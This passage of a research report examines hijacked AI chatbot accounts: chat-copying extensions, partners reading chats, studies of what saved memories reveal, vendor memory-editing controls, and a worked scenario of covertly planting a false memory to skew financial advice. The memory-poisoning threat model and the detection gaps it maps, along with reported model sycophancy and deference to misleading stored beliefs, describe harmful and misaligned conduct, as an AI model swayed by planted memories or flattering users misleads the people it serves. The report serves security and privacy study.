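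People installed the browser extension Urban VPN Proxy as a free privacy tool, but an automatic update on July 9, 2025 added code that collected their AI chats, even when the VPN was off. The publisher shared the data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience. Urban VPN's privacy policy did say that it collected AI prompts and answers and disclosed them for "marketing analytics purposes", but its Chrome store page said that it did not sell user data to third parties outside the approved uses. According to Koi Security, users who had installed the extension before the update never saw the revised consent notice. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this a "grey area", because the publisher technically disclosed the collection but few people would knowingly have agreed to it.

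An extension that only copies chats doesn't give its operator a login, so the operator can learn about the owner but can't change the assistant's memory in the settings. It also captures only the conversations that pass through the browser while it is installed, whereas a stolen token may give access to years of old ones. But changing the password won't stop the copying, because the extension reads the page after the owner has logged in.

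### Partners and relatives

Hijackers who know the account's owner may want to read the conversations more than use the chatbot. Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* describes two such cases, neither of which required technical skill.

A 21-year-old in Canada, whom Bustle calls Claire, was worried that her boyfriend in England had become distant and begun to sound like a chatbot. He had once given her an email address and password so that she could help organize his inbox, and she used them to log in to his ChatGPT account. His most recent question was how to explain the breakup. She also found long discussions about her and screenshots of their messages, which he had uploaded to ask how he should reply.

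Lindsey Hall, a 36-year-old in Austin, was finishing a work email on her boyfriend's computer while he slept. He had previously given her the password. She opened ChatGPT to check the email's tone and saw a chat in the sidebar titled "relationship issues and uncertainty". She read nearly two months of his doubts about her appearance, her past and whether he loved her.

Both men found out because their girlfriends confronted them. Claire told her boyfriend that she had heard about the breakup from "your ChatGPT". He might never have known if she had kept quiet, since reading a chat doesn't add a new one to the history. Neither woman said she had altered anything. Bustle gives only the women's accounts, with some names changed, and chose them for an article about relationships, so they can't show how common this is.

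The same access can be much more dangerous in an abusive relationship. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) summarizes research by Tseng and colleagues, who studied infidelity forums and found that people used shared accounts, among other methods, to spy on their partners. Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of abuse, warns that a partner, relative or friend with access to an account may read messages, delete content, impersonate the owner or change the settings. Both sources discuss online accounts in general. They make it plausible that assistant accounts are misused too, but neither documents a case.

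Survivors of abuse also have reason to tell chatbots things that an abuser would want to know. Torek (2025) writes in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* that survivors use chatbots to look for information about shelters, custody and safety planning. Her examples include how to get a restraining order and whether an abuser can see someone's phone records. A partner who found these questions could learn that the survivor was planning to leave.

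Torek works for the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), a US organisation that raised similar concerns in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025). Both were responding to a court order that required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, and they worried mainly that the chats could come out in legal proceedings. Neither described a partner logging in to a survivor's account.

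In a US lawsuit over email, Andrea Clare, a lawyer in Washington State, alleged that her then-husband unlocked her phone with her thumbprint while she slept and forwarded himself messages from her work account. She said he kept reading her email on a shared iPad after they separated and used what he learned in the divorce. The ABA Journal's *9th Circuit revives lawyer's suit against ex-husband for alleged email snooping* reports that a federal appeals court allowed her case to proceed, but that decision did not establish that her allegations were true. Someone who unlocked a phone this way today could open a chatbot app as easily as an email account.

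Divorce lawyers have begun to warn clients about this. The US firm Weinberger Law Group cautions in *Divorcing?* that a former spouse may still have access to a client's devices through shared passwords, cloud backups or a family computer. In *Careful! What You Tell ChatGPT During Divorce Could Be Used Against You*, the firm explains that a spouse has no right to log in to the other's password-protected accounts and must request chat records through the legal process. This advice shows that lawyers consider the risk realistic, but it isn't evidence of how often such access occurs.

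### Why a covert edit might go unreported

None of the incidents above includes a confirmed covert edit, in which a hijacker changes the owner's saved memories, memory summary or custom instructions without the owner's knowledge. This is weak evidence that covert edits don't happen, because most of the ways these incidents were discovered would not reveal one.

Whiteside saw unfamiliar chats, the software architect saw an unexpected bill, and the boyfriends found out because their girlfriends told them. A hijacker who rewrites a sentence in the settings doesn't need to start a chat or run up a charge, and has good reason to avoid being noticed. To discover the change, the owner would have to open the right settings page and recognize that the sentence was wrong.

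Even if an owner finds a false statement in ChatGPT's memory, it would be difficult to confirm that someone else put it there. ChatGPT now writes and updates much of its memory itself, so the owner may reasonably assume that it misunderstood something. To confirm a covert edit, an investigator would have to rule out both ChatGPT and the owner as the source, and would probably need OpenAI's records of who was logged in at the time.

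Researchers who uncover thefts rarely have such records. Even the companies that run the assistants would need a history of memory changes to compare with their login records.

The absence of reports may be only weak evidence that no covert edits have taken place. If each edit had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be about a 60% chance that none of 50 edits had been reported. The true chance of exposure is unknown, but it is probably low for the reasons above.

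Whether an edit is discovered also depends on who makes it. Someone who tried to steer thousands of owners towards the same product or political view would probably have to put similar text in many accounts, and some of those owners would eventually compare what they had found. A partner who changes one line in one account is much less likely to be discovered, and may know the owner well enough to write something the owner would accept as their own.

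## Studies of what chats and memories reveal about their owner

A hijacker who reads an account can learn more or less about its owner depending on what the owner has told the chatbot and how much of it the assistant saves as memories. Most of the evidence comes from data donation, in which people download their own ChatGPT records and give them to researchers. None of these volunteers is known to have had an account taken over, but their records show what a hijacker would have found.

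### ChatGPT's notes on 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of saved memories. Eighty ChatGPT users donated their records, which they had requested under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited the users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.

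ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", which left a trace in the conversation record. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation message, then worked backwards to the saved text and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants, or about 32 each. The entries show what ChatGPT saved over time, and participants may since have deleted some of those memories.

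The researchers checked the user's message for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" to see who had initiated each entry. Only 84 messages contained one, so ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without a detected request. The search could have missed requests worded differently, and the terms listed in the paper are English, although many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. However, in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, including misspelt ones, and still classed 95% of 7,051 entries as automatic. Many owners may therefore not know what a hijacker would find in their saved memories.

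Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the entries. Names and details of people's economic or social identity were the most common kinds. In 7% of all entries, they found data that the law protects more strictly, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, with health the most common.

The results look more serious when counted by person. Of the participants, 91% had personal data in at least one entry and 35% had health information. The 91% must refer to the 65 people with entries, because 91% of all 80 participants would be 73 people. If the 35% also refers to those 65, ChatGPT had stored health information about 23 of them. OpenAI had said it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

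OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the entries, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 English ones by hand. They agreed with each other on 88% of the labels for personal data, but the model's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. If the model was wrong about 26% of the entries, always in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 2% or as high as 54%, instead of the reported 28%. The errors probably went both ways and partly cancelled out, so the true share may well be close to 28%, but the study can't establish it precisely.

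GPT-4o was more reliable at recognizing psychological information, averaging 93% agreement with the researchers. It found such information in 52% of the entries. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Most were probably less intimate, since 73% of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences. Only 14% recorded emotions, so a hijacker would learn about the owner's desires more often than their fears.

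Most of the notes also accurately reflected what the user had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user's own words and another 14% as following logically from them. It classified the remaining 9% as having weak or no support, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that it was not given. For example, a user who asked for bands like Nirvana got a note that they liked Nirvana. Another note recorded someone's new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, apparently because the user was inventing a character, and a stranger reading it might think this person was a real acquaintance of the user.

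The participants came from a group of 300 donors described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Each donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the results may not apply to occasional users. The researchers paid $5 for a person's conversations, and someone with a damaging secret in their chats might well have declined. Regular users' accounts could therefore contain more sensitive material than the study found.

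The group donated its data between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the records that users can now download no longer include memory entries. Outside researchers would need another method to repeat the study on the new system.

### What owners type

The chats contain far more than the notes. The 300 donors averaged about 460 conversations each over almost two years. Karnam and colleagues, again using GPT-4o, found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges. In a manual check, the model's labels for personal data were 79% accurate. The most common kinds of personal data concerned location, family and friends, health, and business projects.

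More than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job searches and email drafts, which people may think of as routine office work. A cover letter needs a work history, and someone who wants help with a difficult email usually has to explain who the recipient is and what went wrong.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages from paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Meta's Llama 3.3 model detected personal information in 34.5% of them. That share is higher than the 22% above, probably in part because the researchers also counted habits and moods. Users seldom stated their age or gender, and mostly revealed themselves by describing their work, routines and state of mind while asking for help with something else.

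The most dangerous categories each made up a small percentage of the messages but still contained more than a thousand. The model labelled 1.87% of the messages with personal information as containing account credentials, or about 8,000 messages. By the same calculation, about 7,300 concerned sex or dating and 1,600 concerned criminal records. The paper does not report whether any of the credentials still worked, but the pharmacy passwords found in Chase Whiteside's history suggest that at least some people paste in real ones.

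Donors kept disclosing personal information throughout their time using ChatGPT. On average, 52% of a person's messages with personal information fell in the first half of their history and 48% in the second. A hijacker who gets into an account after three years will therefore usually find much more than one who gets in after three months.

### What a reader can infer

People also reveal things that they never state. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described themselves explicitly, then had Llama 3.3 guess the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They graded the guesses with the F1 score, which combines how often a guess is right with how many members of each group the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

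Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed many fluent English speakers from Pakistan and Nigeria in the United States or Britain. It did not identify the age group of any user over 44.

These particular guesses have limited use for a hijacker, since a stealer log already gives the computer's approximate location and the account usually shows the owner's email address. They matter more to owners who hope to protect themselves by leaving personal details out of their chats. For half of the users whose country the model identified reliably, the first 5% of their messages was enough.

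Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a program to place each person at one of three levels on five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and compared its answers with the results of a personality test. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the program was right up to 61% of the time. Guessing among three equally large groups would be right 33% of the time. The program did best with long histories and did poorly on conscientiousness.

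The program was built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. A larger, current model might do better, though Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested GPT-4.1 Mini and two other models on 555 interviews and concluded that their ability to infer personality was still limited.

Desmarais reports that Cögendez and colleagues consider the risk to any one person small and worry more about propaganda campaigns that use personality data from many people. This seems right for personality scores, because a hijacker interested in one owner would learn more from their doctor's name or the state of their marriage than from an uncertain estimate of their extraversion.

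### A long history and a ready-made profile

A hijacker still has to search someone's chat history for the interesting parts. The median user in the four-country sample had written 427 messages in 75 conversations, and the donors in Karnam and colleagues' study had several times as many conversations. Reading all of this would take hours, and a stolen session may not last that long. The saved memories in the two studies averaged 32 and 9 per person, few enough for a hijacker to read in minutes. ChatGPT's newer memory summary should be even more convenient because it is a single overview.

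Zaman and Hoque argue that condensing chats into memory makes the memory more dangerous than the chats themselves. One memory entry, whose details they altered to protect the user, described a 52-year-old who ran a commercial family farm and was attending a rehabilitation programme for severe depression. Many local people could work out who this was if they also knew the town.

Their counts are weaker evidence for the argument than the example is. The table compares the donors' chats with their memory entries, and the same model labeled both.

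| Measure | Chats | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| Labelled as containing personal health information | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Given a risk score above the minimum | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Given one of the two highest risk scores | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Stigmatized conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.1% | 4.7% |

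The model's risk scores suggest that health information was slightly less common in memory than in the chats, although its labels made it appear almost twice as common. More than half of the memory entries labelled as health information received the minimum risk score, which meant that they contained no personal health information. Many of these entries probably recorded only an age, a gender or an occupation, since such details made up 62% of the supposed health disclosures in memory.

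Even the lower figures may be too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that a question about a symptom or drug was about the user's own health unless the user said otherwise. Someone who asked about a parent's medication without mentioning the parent would count as a patient.

Symptoms and stigmatized conditions also made up a smaller share of the health disclosures in memory. ChatGPT's older memory system seems to have favoured lasting facts, which fits Dash and colleagues' finding of many desires and few emotions. A hijacker could learn about the owner quickly from the notes, but much of the most embarrassing material would still be in the chats. A hijacker who read that the owner is going through a divorce, for instance, would know what to search for there.

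A hijacker can also produce a profile from the chats alone. For an experiment on AI agents, *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) used a prompt that turned a participant's ChatGPT messages into a psychological description of up to 20 lines. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that inferred people's health, routines, relationships and goals. It used four messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations, because processing a full history would have cost too much and kept participants waiting. A hijacker who has already copied the chats can spend longer processing them.

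Dash and colleagues trained freely available models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, using entries from just five users. When they applied the models to messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, the resulting notes revealed more sensitive information than ChatGPT's real ones. Switching memory off therefore removes the ready-made profile, but an intruder could still build a new one from the chats unless the owner deletes them too.

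None of these studies measured the contents of ChatGPT's new memory summary. The summary could combine details that the older notes kept separate, but it could also leave out things those notes would have included.

### Comparison with a stolen mailbox

For many criminals, a mailbox is more valuable than a chatbot account. A thief can use it to reset passwords for other services, find bills and real contacts, and write to those contacts from the owner's address. A chatbot account offers none of this unless the owner has connected an email service to it.

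A chatbot account also contains material that the owner never sent to anyone. A mailbox may contain a resignation letter, but the chats may also contain the doubts the owner had in the weeks before it and an angrier version they decided not to send. Lindsey Hall's boyfriend, for example, had told ChatGPT about doubts he had not shared with her.

People also write differently for different readers. In *AI and My Values* (2026), interviewers asked 20 people whether they would know a stranger well after reading all of that person's private messages with friends and family. Only eight said yes, and one of them added that it would depend on who the stranger was talking to. Someone asking a chatbot about an embarrassing illness has no friend or relative to impress, although they may still leave things out.

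In a study by Zaman and Garimella, 212 Indian participants donated their Google search, YouTube and chatbot histories. This is the closest available substitute for comparing the same people's mailboxes and chatbot accounts. Llama 3.3 inferred age, education and voting preference best from the chats, but inferred gender, religion and income better from search records. The differences were mostly modest. This suggests that a chat history reveals about as much as other large personal records, though it is better for inferring some traits and worse for others, and that someone who steals a chat history and another such record will learn more than from either alone.

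Stolen chatbot accounts also add to an old risk for companies. Ryan Anschutz of IBM compared them to business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a work mailbox. He told Hurley that an intruder could "sit, and watch, and discover what you're trying to develop". The comparison fits spying better than the usual form of the crime, which depends on sending a colleague a convincing request for payment. The intruder would still need a mailbox or another way to reach the colleague.

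### Extortion, fraud and impersonation

In the documented cases of people reading someone else's chats and acting on them, the readers were partners, not extortionists. The publisher of Urban VPN Proxy shared users' conversations with a data broker for marketing. The best-documented motive of strangers who take over accounts is still free use of the AI models. The evidence for extortion, targeted fraud and impersonation is that the accounts contain the necessary information, which makes these uses plausible but does not show that they happen.

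Extortion requires a secret that the owner would pay to protect. The donated chats include thousands of messages about sex, crime and stigmatized illnesses, and finding such messages no longer takes much work. Zaman and Garimella sorted more than a million messages with a model that anyone can download, and a criminal could do the same with the contents of many stolen accounts. None of the takeovers described earlier led to a reported demand for money, but victims of extortion have good reason to keep quiet, so a few cases could easily have gone unreported.

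An extortionist could also mistake fiction for fact. Roleplay made up 6.4% of the conversations in Karnam and colleagues' sample, and an invented confession may look much like a real one. The threat might still work if the owner expects other people to make the same mistake.

Targeted fraud may be the easier crime, since it can succeed with information that the owner doesn't consider secret. Zaman and Hoque found that 8.6% of the chats with health disclosures named a specific hospital, clinic or doctor. A caller who knows the clinic, the complaint and the approximate date of the appointment would sound convincing when asking for an overdue payment. A hijacker who finds a working password in the chats can use it without deceiving anyone.

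The chats give an impersonator samples of the owner's writing, the names of people close to them and the background to their current disputes. James Shank of the security company Expel warned in Hurley's article that thieves with valid tokens could pose as legitimate users at work. He described this as a possibility, not something he had seen, and added that "the world hasn't yet seen all the ways" attackers will abuse these logins. To deceive the owner's friends or family, a hijacker would also have to reach them through a channel they trust. Even with convincing details from the chats, a message from a new phone number or an unfamiliar email address could give the hijacker away.

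## What product documentation shows about changing stored memories

A hijacker who can read an account could also covertly edit what the assistant remembers, using the same settings that let the owner correct it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe these settings in their help pages, along with some of what the owner could see after an edit. The help pages can't show whether anyone misuses the settings, and a product may have undocumented safeguards.

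A memory entry is something the assistant has recorded, such as a note that the owner is vegetarian. Its source is the material behind it, such as a chat in which the owner asked for a meatless lasagne. Changing the entry leaves the chat intact, and deleting the chat may not remove the entry. OpenAI therefore tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, and then to check the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. This separation can help the owner of a hijacked account, because the chat may still show what they said after someone has changed the entry.

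### ChatGPT's saved memories and memory summary

Saved memories are the easiest to check because each is a separate note. Users can delete a note in the settings or by asking ChatGPT to forget it, and some accounts also let users edit notes directly. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users*, users of an older version of the list could copy their notes out but not paste them back in, and had to restore each one by asking ChatGPT to remember it again.

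The most useful trace of a changed memory is its version history. OpenAI lists this among the controls for saved memories in the October 2026 version of its help page, though not every plan and platform has it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* reports that users can return a memory to an earlier version, so an owner with this feature might recover the original text. OpenAI doesn't explain how far back the history goes or whether it records the time and device of each change. Without those details, an owner could see that a memory had changed but not whether a hijacker, ChatGPT or the owner had changed it.

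OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but it doesn't offer owners access to the logs. OpenAI mentions only deleted memories, so the logs may not include the old wording of an edited note. If an owner discovers a missing note after six weeks, OpenAI may no longer have a record of it either.

Users can correct the memory summary by typing into a text field or by highlighting a passage and editing it. They can also add information and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. Another option deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns memory off. OpenAI mentions no version history for the summary, so an owner who finds a false statement there may have no earlier text to compare it with.

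The summary may also leave out the detail that someone changed. In the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* on OpenAI's user forum, Deltarune complained that users could no longer see exactly what ChatGPT remembered or manage it item by item. Another participant worried that detailed notes about health, supplements and medication could be reduced to a line about insomnia and sleeping pills. A third asked for version history and a way to pin memories so that ChatGPT could not rewrite them. These users relied heavily on the old list and probably aren't typical, but their objection also applies to covert edits, because someone checking the summary for a false detail may find only a general statement that is still true.

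Someone signing as Mark G. replied in the thread that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories, but OpenAI calls that older list "legacy" on its help page. Switching between the two doesn't delete the chat history, but OpenAI doesn't explain how an edited note carries over between them. Still, ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved notes, so a false one could well influence the new summary.

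### Custom instructions and past chats

Users can change or delete their custom instructions at any time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the higher plans. The lower limit is enough for a couple of hundred words on how ChatGPT should treat the account's owner.

OpenAI says in one place that changes to custom instructions apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, and in another that they apply only to future conversations. It also says that earlier versions of the instructions still appear in the chat history. If the owner can see the old text there, they could estimate when the change happened by comparing chats from different dates. Data exports also include custom instructions, so an export made before the takeover would give the owner a copy of the original text.

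ChatGPT can draw on past chats when it answers. Anyone logged in to the account can add to these chats by having another one, which normally stays in the history where the owner can find it. Users can also delete chats, including those ChatGPT lists as having influenced an answer. The memory controls OpenAI describes don't include a way to rewrite an old chat.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again. A false entry that the owner deleted could therefore return if the hijacker's conversation is still there. ChatGPT could also use the owner's chats to recreate a true entry that a hijacker deleted.

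OpenAI announced locked chats in its *ChatGPT release notes* in October 2026. The feature hides selected conversations until the user enters a four-digit PIN or passes the device's own check, such as a fingerprint. But locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it, so someone without the PIN might still learn about the chat from the memory summary.

### Fresh logins, alerts and the Sources list

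OpenAI's directions for changing memory and custom instructions do not include re-entering a password, so an open session is probably enough to change either. *Beware EviLLM* reports findings consistent with this for custom instructions. OpenAI can require another proof of identity during a session, as it does for locked chats.

OpenAI also doesn't describe any alert to the owner when someone changes what ChatGPT remembers. The closest feature is security history, which OpenAI introduced on September 25, 2026. It lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings such as multi-factor authentication, with the time, location and device where available. OpenAI doesn't include changes to memory or custom instructions in its description of what the feature covers. Security history might have shown Chase Whiteside the logins from Sri Lanka, but it might not show a partner using the owner's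 unlocked laptop as a separate sign-in. OpenAI's advice on suspected takeovers also doesn't mention checking stored memories.

An owner is more likely to come across a changed entry through Sources, a list that may appear below a personalized answer. The list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. The owner can open an item, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark a source as irrelevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, the feature arrived with the model GPT-5.5 Instant, before the memory summary.

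Sources appears beside the answer it helps to explain, so the owner might find a false note without searching the settings. But OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer, and it doesn't say whether the list shows who wrote a note or what the note said before. Experiments and surveys can help to show whether owners open the list and recognize a false item.

### Claude's topic files

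The owner of a Claude account can open a list of remembered topics in the settings and read, edit or delete the short file for each one. They can also ask Claude in a chat to change a memory. In Anthropic's example, the owner corrects a company's old name in one file, and Claude then gets it right in every later conversation. A false correction would presumably carry over to later conversations too.

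Anthropic doesn't say whether these edits require a fresh login or whether the files have a version history. A user can also reset the entire memory, including each project's separate memory, but cannot undo the reset. An owner who found Claude's memory empty would know something had happened, but would be much less likely to notice a changed sentence in one file.

Anthropic alerts users to some new memories. If the owner has allowed Claude to remember sensitive topics, such as health or religion, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves a memory about one. During a takeover, the hijacker would see this notice, because it appears to whoever is using Claude at that moment. Anthropic doesn't describe a second notice for the owner. It also doesn't say that the notice appears when someone edits a file in the settings.

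Businesses that use Claude also have little evidence of changes to stored memories. The audit log for Anthropic's Enterprise plan records when an administrator turns memory on or off for the whole organisation, but Anthropic states that the log doesn't record individual members' memory edits. Administrators can't view those memories directly either. Ordinary access logs cover memory entries, so an investigator might learn that someone had opened an employee's memory but not what that person changed.

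When Claude searches old conversations, it shows the search and links to the chats it refers to. These links are similar to ChatGPT's Sources list, but Anthropic describes them only for searches, so an answer based on a changed topic file might have no link to reveal the change.

Claude's data exports include its memory, so an owner can check the current memory against an old export. When someone requests an export, Anthropic emails the account's address a download link that works for 24 hours and only for someone signed in to the account. An owner who receives this email without having requested an export has good reason to suspect an intruder. Anthropic describes no comparable email for a memory edit. Zaman and Hoque noticed that ChatGPT's exports no longer seem to include memories, so ChatGPT owners may have to copy theirs by hand.

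### Gemini and imported memories

In *Make the switch* (2026), Google announced tools for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it remembers, then pastes the list into Gemini. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini then creates a new chat thread and uses the information in later conversations. The account owner can therefore see an unexpected import in the chat list.

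A second tool imports whole chat histories as zip files of up to 5 GB. Each imported chat has an icon, and the owner can delete a single chat or an entire import. If someone uploads the history again, Gemini adds any new conversations and overwrites those it imported before. This can change the source, and Google doesn't say whether it keeps the earlier version. The tools are only for adults with personal accounts and are not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

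Users control the memories that Gemini forms itself mainly through its editable summary. Google's import instructions don't cover alerts, version history or fresh logins for that summary.

Claude can also import memories from pasted text. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Claude extracts the main points and saves them as separate entries, which the user can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

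An import can also carry a false entry to a new assistant. Anthropic suggests prompting the old assistant for the date of each memory and, where possible, the user's own words. But the resulting text doesn't include the original conversations or the version history. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude after an unnoticed takeover could import the false entry without the chats that contradict it. Gemini's second tool reduces this problem because it imports the chats too.

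The table compares the documented controls. None of the instructions for changing stored memories include logging in again, and the only alert the companies describe for a new memory is Claude's notice about sensitive topics.

| Stored material | What a logged-in person can do | What the owner could see afterwards | What the maker leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | Add, delete and, on some accounts, edit | The current note, its version history on some accounts, and sometimes an item in Sources | Whether the history identifies the time and device of a change |
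| ChatGPT memory summary | Add, correct, play down or delete | The current summary | Whether earlier versions exist, and how long a correction lasts |
| ChatGPT custom instructions | Add, edit or delete | The current text, earlier versions in old chats, and sometimes an item in Sources | Whether changes affect existing chats |
| ChatGPT past chats | Add or delete | The remaining chats, and sometimes an item in Sources | How quickly memory reflects a deletion |
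| Claude topic files | Add, edit, delete or reset | The current files, and copies in earlier data exports | Whether Anthropic keeps a record of edits outside the business audit log |
| Material imported into Gemini | Add, overwrite or delete | A new thread for memories, and an icon on imported chats | Whether overwritten chats remain recoverable |

### A reversed note about savings

Suppose ChatGPT has recorded that the owner is "careful with savings, avoids debt", and a hijacker replaces this with a note that the owner is comfortable with debt and sees little point in saving. The false note could affect the advice ChatGPT gives about the owner's money. OpenAI already let paying users in the United States connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, and began extending this to free users there in October 2026. Measuring how much a false note changes ChatGPT's answers requires experiments.

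Traces of the original preference would probably survive in several places. The owner may once have asked how to clear a credit card balance before the interest was due, and another note may record that they are saving for a deposit on a flat. If the account has version history, it may also contain the old note. These traces could help the owner prove that the new note is false, but ChatGPT would not necessarily use them to correct it.

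With the older list of saved memories, the false note would probably stay, and it could sit beside the true one about the deposit. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT rewrites a saved memory when older chats contradict it, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends these notes for anything the user wants ChatGPT to "always keep in mind". OpenAI acknowledged that saved memories could contradict one another, in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026). ChatGPT might also draw on the old chats when it answers, and OpenAI doesn't explain which source would take priority.

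The outcome is harder to predict in the rebuilt system, where the hijacker would enter the false preference as a correction to the memory summary. Dreaming, the background process that updates ChatGPT's memory, could handle the conflict in at least three ways.

ChatGPT might restore the old preference. If the owner has discussed budgets in forty chats, it could give those chats more weight than a single correction. This is possible because ChatGPT can recreate memories from remaining chats. But to restore the preference, it would have to overrule a statement that seems to come from the owner, rather than just fill a gap.

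It might combine the two and record that the owner used to save carefully but has become more relaxed about borrowing. A system designed to keep up with changes in people's lives could process a hijacker's edit as an ordinary change of mind.

The summary might instead keep the false preference. This seems the most likely result, at least at first, because OpenAI invites users to correct the summary. Corrections would be of little use, especially to owners who had changed their minds, if information from older chats immediately replaced them. The feature that lets owners update the summary would then also preserve the false entry.

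OpenAI's published evaluations test whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. OpenAI doesn't report a test in which a correction contradicts a long history, or explain how quickly new chats can change the summary. If the owner keeps asking for help paying off debts, those conversations might eventually displace the false preference.

Privacy protections may also keep the chats that best show the owner's attitude to debt out of the assistant's memory. ChatGPT users can give a project its own memory, separate from their other chats. If the owner discusses money only in such a project, those chats can't correct a false preference stored outside it. Anthropic similarly designed Claude not to save memories from chats in which it used the owner's linked financial accounts, and not to search those chats later.

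In Claude's current system, if an intruder reversed what a topic file said, the change would probably remain until someone edited the file or the owner said something that led Claude to update it. Anthropic describes Claude saving topics during conversations, not regularly rebuilding them from past conversations. The older system refreshes its summary daily, so the owner's past statements are more likely to return. It also stores imported information as individual "memory edits" in a list the owner can review, where a false import might still appear as a separate item after Claude had blended it into the summary.

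If the hijacker put the reversed preference in ChatGPT's custom instructions, old chats would probably not replace it, because OpenAI describes no background process that revises this text. Even after years of conversations about avoiding debt, ChatGPT could still receive an instruction, apparently from the owner, to assume the opposite.

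## Experiments on how changed memories alter an assistant's answers

A false memory can harm the account's owner only if the assistant acts on it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT's rebuilt memory system in June 2026, it tested how often ChatGPT acted on true memories. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT scored 71.3% on following users' preferences, up from 55.3% for the 2025 system, and 82.8% on recalling facts about users, up from 67.9%.

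OpenAI based the recall test on requests like the one for an underwater flash, and gave credit to answers that used the relevant facts correctly. To test preferences, it checked, for example, whether a vegetarian who asked for meal ideas got vegetarian ones. A third test used questions whose answers change with time, and ChatGPT's score on it rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

The memories in OpenAI's examples are all true, so the scores don't measure how ChatGPT handles a false one. They do strongly suggest how it would, because a false preference can be worded exactly like a true one. If ChatGPT has become better at giving meat-free recipes to people recorded as vegetarian, it has presumably also become better at giving them to a meat-eater whom a hijacker has recorded as vegetarian. This reasoning is weaker when the owner's chats contradict the false entry, since a system that draws on many chats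 is more likely to come across the truth.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both good and bad uses of memory. It gave 18 models invented memories, some of which should have shaped the answer and some of which should not. Models that used the helpful memories well also tended to let the others distort their answers, but the correlation was weak. Gemini 3 Pro failed to make full use of helpful memories in only 4% of cases, but it deferred to the user's stored beliefs at least once in every case designed to test that. Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both, with failure rates of 59% and 96%, so a model can use helpful memories poorly and still be swayed by misleading ones.

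### Agreement with the user

Several experiments measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each containing a doubtful claim from a fictional user. Sometimes the message came alone, sometimes after a one-paragraph profile of that user, and sometimes after someone else's profile. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with a claim it should have challenged. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 92% of the 299 answers checked.

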